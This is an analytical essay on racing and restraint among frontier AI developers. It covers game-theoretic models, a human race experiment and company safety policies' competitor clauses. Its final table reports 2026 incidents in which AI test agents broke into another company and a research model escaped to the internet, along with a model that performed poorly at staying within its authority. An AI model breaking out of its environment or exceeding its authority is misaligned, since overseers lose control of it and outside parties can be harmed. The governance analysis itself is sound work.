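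The case for any pause depends on safety research producing results. If researchers learned nothing in a month, *V* would be negative, and delay would only prolong the danger. Developers would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. At both three quarters of the assumed rate of learning and twice that rate, developers race at the 95 per cent limit, but the risk is 89 per cent at the slower rate and 44 per cent at the faster one.

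The payoff leaves out revenue during the takeoff period, so the result doesn't account for the lost sales and fixed costs that worry investors. Including them could make restraint more expensive, because customers want new models, or less expensive, because a developer that does less research has more computing power to sell. Each developer also chooses its research share once for the whole period, so none can pause for six weeks and resume if the others don't pause too.

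## When rivals hold back without a regulator

In Gan's model, developers cannot change speed once the race has begun. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Both firms care only about profit, and each can either race, developing at full speed, or pace, slowing down so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms sometimes pace without a regulator, because a disaster would end both firms' profits and each knows that the other wants to avoid one.

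### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI. It rises at a constant rate *g* per year, which neither firm controls. Because *g* is between 0 and 1, safety always improves, but more slowly than a racing firm's capability.

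The hazard depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. It is zero at or below the threshold and positive above it, where it either stays level or rises with the distance. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each discounts future profits at rate *r*. In a disaster, a firm loses only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to the harm to everyone else.

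This example uses α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3 in their formulas, all per year, with a hazard of 0.15 per year everywhere above the threshold. The values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI companies.

### What a leader's pause sets off

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy sets a firm's speed according to its position:

- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
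- A firm that is ahead races to a distance above the threshold that it chooses, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety arrives first, the leader moves with the threshold at speed *g* while the rival closes the rest of the gap.
- Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and move with it at speed *g* once they reach it. If they are a little above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, both race forever.

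The leader picks the distance that earns it the most, which can be zero (it stops immediately) or infinite (it never stops). Level firms won't wait if the lost growth and the danger during the wait outweigh the value they place on safety. In the example, they wait only if they are less than about six months of racing past the threshold, and then for at most a year. So this kind of restraint can keep firms near the threshold, but it may not bring them back once they are far past it.

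A leader that follows the strategy behaves much like a developer with a unilateral gate, because it stops when its capability has outpaced its safeguards. The rival does best to keep racing, since slowing down would lengthen the leader's wait and make the leader less willing to pause at all. A competitor that continues at full speed during the leader's pause is therefore not evidence that restraint has failed. The leader learns whether the rival will hold back only once the rival has caught up.

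A rival two months behind needs two months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, and four months to catch one moving at half speed. A six-week hold would end before the rival caught up, so no one would learn whether it would have held back too.

The leader also gives up its whole lead, which matters more when the lead is long. In the example, a leader on the threshold that is more than about eleven months ahead would rather race forever than let a rival catch up. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that a longer lead leaves more room for caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, caution lasts until the lead is gone, so the leader loses less by being cautious when the race is close.

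### How much danger it takes

Suppose two firms are level and on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year with no risk of disaster, and their future profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times current annual profit. If they race, their profits grow at α − β a year, but only until a disaster occurs.

Because the hazard may rise as they race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. Racing is then worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + effective hazard). Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

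effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2 a year, the cutoff is 0.1 a year, or a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster in any year. The hazard in the example, 0.15, is above this cutoff, so pacing is worth more than racing (five years of current profit compared with four).

A firm that slows down gives up more if its rival races regardless. The rival's progress cuts into the firm's profits whether or not it slows, so slowing reduces its growth by (1 − *g*)α. In the example that is 0.25 a year, which corresponds to a 22 per cent chance of disaster in a year. These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. For each region, we ask which plans are an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own plan.

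| Effective hazard | In the example | Which plans are an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.10 a year | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 0.10 to 0.25 a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.25 a year | Pacing only |

When the hazard is low, each firm gets at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. No promise or threat can keep both firms on the threshold permanently, because staying there yields a lower payoff. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down, so both firms always racing is not an equilibrium.

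"Low" here means low relative to profits. With a constant hazard of 0.08 a year, both firms race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 55 per cent. A regulator that counted the harm to the public would want them to stop long before stopping served their own interests.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.10 to 0.06, so the same two firms could pace at a hazard of 0.08. Spending on safety research might therefore make pacing possible even if it didn't change the danger of going above the threshold.

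But cooperation between firms is not always safe. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing above the threshold while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, and the example meets the conditions for this equilibrium. Two companies that have learned to trust each other might prefer this arrangement, although it exposes everyone to a risk that pacing avoids.

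### What each firm expects of the other

Between the two cutoffs, both firms would rather both pace than both race, but either outcome can happen. A firm does best by racing if it expects its rival to race, and by pacing if it expects its rival to pace once they are level.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a leader slows down until its rival draws level, and the rival then races on. The leader ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. In the example with a two-month lead, the loss is about 3 per cent. If the rival does hold back once it is level, the leader gains 19 per cent. On these numbers, a leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 14 per cent chance that its rival will reciprocate. The threshold is low because the leader can start racing again from level terms if the rival doesn't hold back.

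A firm's option to start again also deters its rival from racing. In one plan that sustains pacing, both firms keep to the threshold until either departs from it, and then both race forever. The threat is credible because, at these hazards, a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too.

If one firm instead promised to pace forever, whatever its rival did, the rival in the example would earn twice as much by racing past it as by pacing alongside it. In the middle region, a rival can therefore profit by exploiting an unconditional unilateral gate. A gate that the developer will drop if the rival keeps racing can hold both of them back. But the developer has to threaten to join a race that it believes is dangerous, and may have to carry out the threat.

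David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* leaves no such room for restraint, because it assumes that the rival will accelerate regardless and that second place is worth almost nothing. Waiting then cannot lower the danger, since the rival will deploy its AI anyway. A disaster would do a firm the same harm whether it waits or deploys, so that harm doesn't affect its choice.

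Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected cost of a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way. The main disagreement is over whether a firm's restraint can change what its rival does. Tan's conclusion is hard to avoid if it can't, but if it can, a firm that slows down may get something in return.

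### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm's threat to respond to a rival works only if the firm can see what the rival has done. AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, the other firm cannot see it, and it earns no profit and causes no danger.

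A firm that secretly races during the lag gains *L*(1 − *g*) units of capability over a rival that is still pacing. With a lag of six months and *g* = 0.5, the lead is three months. The rival starts to race once it sees the first deployment, but it never closes the gap because both firms are then racing at full speed. The cheating firm keeps its higher profits until a disaster ends them, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

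Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it even when the rival never reacts. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard also stays below (1 − *g*)α at every distance above the threshold, there is a longest lag at which firms can still pace. For the example it comes out as follows:

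| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.09 a year | None |
| 0.11 a year | 4 months |
| 0.12 a year | 8 months |
| 0.15 a year | 22 months |
| 0.20 a year | 55 months |
| 0.25 a year or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. At a hazard of 0.11, a developer that could hide its progress for five months would cheat, and its rival, expecting this, would not hold back either. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the time progress stays hidden by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who check a developer's work with employee-like access.

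The formal model may understate the problem. A developer can use a hidden AI model to build the next one, so the secret lead could grow by more than *L*(1 − *g*). But internal use can itself be dangerous, which would make cheating less attractive to a firm that understood the risk.

Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, presents a companion model in which a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm fears that its rival will never stop. The outcome then depends on how much the firms trust each other as well as how quickly they notice a stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, an immediate joint stop and an endless race are both possible. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

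In an example using values from their charts, with time in abstract units, each firm sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes two units on average to arrive, both firms can stop together immediately. If it takes 1.25 units, they can't, because each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped that it would rather go second. If it takes half a unit, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can count on a willing rival to follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, even if a larger one would make them better.

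### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival's risk-taking. They recruited 471 people online, paired them as competing companies, and included 338 of them in the main regressions.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

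Unsafe moves carried a delayed risk. A setback could wipe out everything a player had earned in the race, but only if that player won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds, with a 60 per cent maximum, faced a 40 per cent risk.

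The rules imply these expected earnings for players who stick to one move throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 60 and 90 per cent, these numbers resemble Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where the better reply to a rival who always plays Safe, or always plays Unsafe, is to play the same. The resemblance is imperfect because players could mix their moves. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who made none, and in the 60 per cent group it carried a risk of under 7 per cent.

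Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. People did not play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. From the second round on, players in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after the first results did not match their predictions. Players' taste for risk in a separate gambling task also did not predict their moves.

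In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just moved Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move (coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64 in the two fullest regressions). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. The preregistered model gave a weaker result, a coefficient of 0.28 that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Neither analysis establishes cause, because each move also depends on everything both players did earlier.

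The effect of falling behind is less robust than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this effect was significant only when the regression also included the player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect had the opposite sign.

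The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about AI companies, which is that a player who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings. There was no shared disaster of the kind that drives restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The results suggest that people respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which is part of what a threat to race requires. They don't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that would hit both sides.

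### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the hazard and can see where the safety threshold lies, but AI developers cannot confidently do either. If they disagree about the hazard, the less worried developer can lead both to race. Suppose that, in the example, one developer estimates the hazard at 0.05 a year and the other at 0.15. The first prefers racing whatever the other does. The second would pace if its rival shared its estimate, but 0.15 is too low to justify slowing down alone, so it races too.

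Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. This suggests that several rivals see some danger. But public statements are easy to make and don't show how large a hazard each company has in mind.

The hazard also has to be large relative to the growth at stake, which in AI has been very fast. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter, a rate of about 1.5 a year. If all of that growth came from better models and profits grew equally fast, then with safety advancing at half speed the lower cutoff would be 0.74 a year, or a 52 per cent chance of disaster each year. No company can grow like that for long, so the real cutoff is probably much lower. The 75 per cent chance over 18 months that Gan assumed for a full-speed race averages 0.92 a year, which is above even the 0.74 cutoff.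 The 5 to 10 per cent risk reported in surveys of AI researchers would be far below that cutoff, even if all of it fell within a single year.

Pauses are also hard to observe. A rival can see a release, but may be unable to tell a real pause from a quiet period before the next one. A leading developer that wants its pause to prompt rivals to pause too therefore has to find a way to prove that it has stopped.

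Restraint is also harder to sustain among more rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, they argue that their result under perfect visibility extends to more, because each firm that stops knows that all the others will see it and stop in turn. This requires every firm to respond. If a leader has four close rivals and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent.

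There is little experimental evidence on group size. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the volunteers' race in groups of up to five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, so Pham and colleagues treat the results as exploratory, not as a substitute for human data.

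Patience matters most when the danger builds up gradually. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by 0.1 a year for each unit of capability above it, with the other values as in the example. Firms that discount the future at 30 per cent a year then face an effective hazard of about 0.15 and can pace. At 60 per cent, the effective hazard falls to about 0.09, below the cutoff, because firms give little weight to the worst of the danger, which comes later.

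When developers are less patient, pacing also works only with a shorter lag. With a constant hazard of 0.15, raising the discount rate from 30 to 40 per cent cuts the longest workable lag from 22 months to 15. A developer with large fixed computing bills, or with investors who expect growth every quarter, may behave like the less patient firm even if its managers take the danger seriously.

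## What company safety policies say about competitors

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a promise lapses if a rival keeps racing. Frontier developers' safety policies contain similar provisions, called competitor clauses here, that let a developer's duties change with what its rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has had a competitor clause in some form since 2023, and the company has rewritten the clause several times over the policy's nine versions.

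### From a commitment to a plan

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The policy centred on a public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated this commitment in a central sentence that did not make it conditional on what rivals did.

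Anthropic's safety policy had a competitor clause before the 2026 rewrite that drew attention to it. In 2023 the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. By 2025 the exception was wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

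Anthropic also relaxed other parts of the policy. In October 2024, after finishing its latest round of full evaluations three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard had to stop. It gave reasons each time, and some were good, such as that rushing makes tests worse.

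By 2026, the most important threshold was the point at which AI could do much of the work of AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company replaced its old commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. At the threshold for automated research, the policy recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the developer's models. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and monitor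 all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings. It could do all of this without reaching the level of safety it recommends.

### When Anthropic must wait

The competitor clause is now Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The clause's two duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

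| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must do | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is alone | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment as needed | When it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safeguards | Strong evidence that all of them can make a strong argument for containment | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary | When it matches them, as far as it can tell |
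| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence of this | Make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay | When it matches the safeguard |
| None of these, or too little evidence to tell | None | Nothing under the appendix | Not applicable |

Anthropic has a duty to delay if it is alone at the front or if everyone near the front is careful. One careless rival close behind is enough to remove the duty, even if three others have excellent safeguards. Doubt also removes it, because Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence that it is in one of these situations. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

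When Anthropic is alone, the size of its lead limits how long it has to wait. Leads over American rivals are usually a few months at most, and Amodei puts the gap to Chinese models at generally six to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. The appendix doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead". If "soon" means within six months, a leader with a typical lead over American rivals would never have to wait. If a lead stops being significant at one month, a developer two months ahead would have to wait about a month at most.

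Because the appendix's duty to delay applies only to automated research, it also does not cover a model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not greatly speed up AI research. For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters on dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass them.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They face extra requirements if they justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If the company also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, its regular Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and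 describe the benefits of continuing and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company, must also approve the report. The trust may be a limited check, since the founders and employees can together overrule it, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus.

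An outside reviewer must see an almost complete version of the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer can publish disagreements but has no power to stop the model.

Anthropic can still pause when the appendix does not require it, and it added a reminder of this in April 2026. It also promises to "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

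### Whether the threshold has been reached

Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold these duties depend on. In February 2026, the threshold was a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. In July, it excluded cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but total progress is steady or slowing for other reasons.

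There are now two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

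Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, effective computing power grows 9-fold. In a year at double the rate, it would grow 81-fold.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

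On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

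Both statements can be true, but they make it hard to tell whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, as the appendix puts it. Even if it will, it would have to wait only if it also had clear evidence about its competitors. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

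A developer may have honest reasons for redefining a threshold as it gets closer and understands the problem better. Entergy also changed its limits at the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant after reaching them, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff checked the new calculation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

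### How other companies' clauses differ

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said the company could relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI's leadership would decide, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. The company would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with information to support that claim.

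Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It would judge this itself, and it committed to no minimum level of safeguards and no special duty to publish.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserved its highest risk category for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival released an equally capable model, Meta's own model could therefore fall outside that category. Meta's managers would decide whether it did. Any of these companies may have changed its policy since 2025.

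OpenAI's 2025 clause let the company relax its safeguards only after it established certain facts about a rival, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only after it establishes certain facts about its rivals. OpenAI's clause was therefore stricter when little was known about what competitors were doing, which is common.

OpenAI's minimum was less demanding than it sounds, because a developer can have more safeguards than a rival with almost none and still have very few. The main protection was the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI would judge whether it had.

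### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic justifies version 3.0 by noting that the total risk from AI depends on many developers. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

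Total risk depends on many developers, but one developer's restraint can still reduce it. In Gan's model, a near halt by one of three developers did so. The effect of restraint also depends on the kind of danger. If a rival already offers a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, an attacker gains little from a second one, and Anthropic's filters prevent less harm. But a rival's badly trained model does not make Anthropic's own model less likely to escape human control.

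Marginal risk is a poor guide when dangers add up. As an invented example, suppose that a rival's model carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that each of five other developers would add an independent 2 per cent chance by going ahead without strong safeguards. If one does so, the total rises only to 11.8 per cent, so each can call its own contribution small. If all five do, it rises to 18.6 per cent. Anthropic's duties to delay concern automated research, where much of the danger is losing control of a model, so a rival's carelessness is a weaker reason to go ahead there than it would be for misuse.

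If the leading developer stopped, the least careful developers might not set the pace, because the runner-up might be nearly as careful as the leader. The argument that they would also assumes that the field would move about as fast without the developer that stopped. Amodei's concession that a leader speeds up the field counts against that assumption, and thezvi objected that Anthropic's "race to the top" induces other companies to race to superintelligence too.

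McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed by saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. This gives some support to this objection. If he is right, Anthropic's methods could also speed up its rivals when they leak or when competitors infer them from its products. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but a pause by Anthropic would reduce it.

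The claim that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research is most convincing for a long stop. A company that stopped building frontier models for years would probably lose revenue, staff and access to the models most worth studying. A short stop can instead increase safety research. Mathur reported that when Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The claim therefore supports limiting how long a developer waits alone, but gives little reason to avoid waiting altogether.

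A more serious problem is that almost any developer can make Anthropic's argument. If five companies agreed on how they ranked from most to least careful, the first four could each say that stopping would leave the field to someone worse. The least careful company could not say this, but it is also the least likely to stop.

Amodei also rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise goes further than anything in Appendix A because it does not depend on rivals. thezvi saw no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong, or why he would then stop. He also wanted to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer, since the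 danger from authoritarian states would not be a reason to oppose it.

### What a revisable promise is worth

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for version 3.0 of the policy at Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Anthropic now publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. It argues that ambitious public goals push teams to do work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. It also avoids committing to a list of controls that may later prove wrong.

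Karnofsky's side can also point out that Anthropic could always revise the old policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Mowshowitz thinks this does not settle the matter. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but believes it broke promises people had relied on. He thinks the broken promises make trust and coordination harder among AI companies and between them and governments. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites aysja, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, who objected that Anthropic does not seem to trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause.

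The critics seem right about how a rival would see the policy. A competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to predict what Anthropic will do in six months, and Anthropic has produced nine versions of the policy in less than three years. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival might get no notice.

A regulator also has reason to be cautious about relying on Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's AI safety law, so that framework, rather than the voluntary policy, sets out how Anthropic will meet its duties under the law.

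Yet Anthropic says, and Mowshowitz largely agrees, that the old promise helped get OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks, and that the idea was later included in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Revisable promises can evidently lead others to copy a practice. It is less clear that they can get a rival to give up months of progress, a much bigger sacrifice than writing a policy.

GovAI cautiously supports Anthropic's update. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not follow. It also values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap because they make Anthropic's decisions more transparent, although they still rely largely on self-reporting. But it worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. GovAI thinks that whether the update does more good than harm will depend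 on how Anthropic carries it out and how others react.

The condition that all close competitors have strong safeguards may also be very hard to meet. Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The same objection applies to this part of the appendix, but not to Anthropic's duty to delay when it is alone, because that duty requires nothing of its rivals.

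### When a rival releases first

Suppose Anthropic has built a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It holds the model back because it cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Then a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

If a rival released a model with weaker safeguards while Anthropic was waiting, Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required it to keep waiting unless it used the exception for rivals without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the duty to wait ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which would probably be the day of the rival's release. Anthropic would not have to match the rival's safeguards, because they are weaker than its own.

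The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported in February that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. This fairly describes Anthropic's obligations but is too strong as a prediction, since Anthropic could still choose to wait.

If Anthropic went ahead with a model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed, it would have to publish an analysis of the model's risks on release. If it relied heavily on the rival's release to justify going ahead and judged the industry-wide risk to be high, the board and the trust would have to approve the decision, and Anthropic would have to publish the comparison with its competitor. It would also keep at least its current protections against misuse in weapons development. It would no longer have to make a strong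 argument that catastrophic risk was contained, which it had been waiting to complete.

The other companies' 2025 clauses would also loosen, without putting pressure on the rival to improve. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to a level just above the rival's, if it judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind could decide that too few developers had adopted similar protocols. Meta might no longer regard its own model as uniquely enabling a catastrophe.

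If the rival did strengthen its safeguards, Anthropic would again have to match them, and delay until it had, but only once Anthropic had strong evidence that every other competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, could also make a strong argument for safety.

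## What developers did when safety gates cost them time

Frontier developers' safety policies give them wide latitude to proceed when a rival does, but in the second half of 2026 several of them paused training or held back models anyway. OpenAI interrupted training twice and withheld a model it had planned to release. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training over the summer and in November postponed its next model. Meta delayed a launch. The companies made these decisions themselves, and none needed an outsider's permission to resume.

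The table compares the holds with the fullest public record. Three affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

| Hold | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Work on GPT-6 Astra that met tighter controls | A break-in at another company by its test agents | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's own judgement |
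| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and outside cyber tests | Other training | Came after break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | Anthropic's own judgement |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna | A research model's escape to the internet | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs, and a ban on internet access |
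| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Work on a successor | Poor results at staying within its authority | Cancelled | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | Small-scale research | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |
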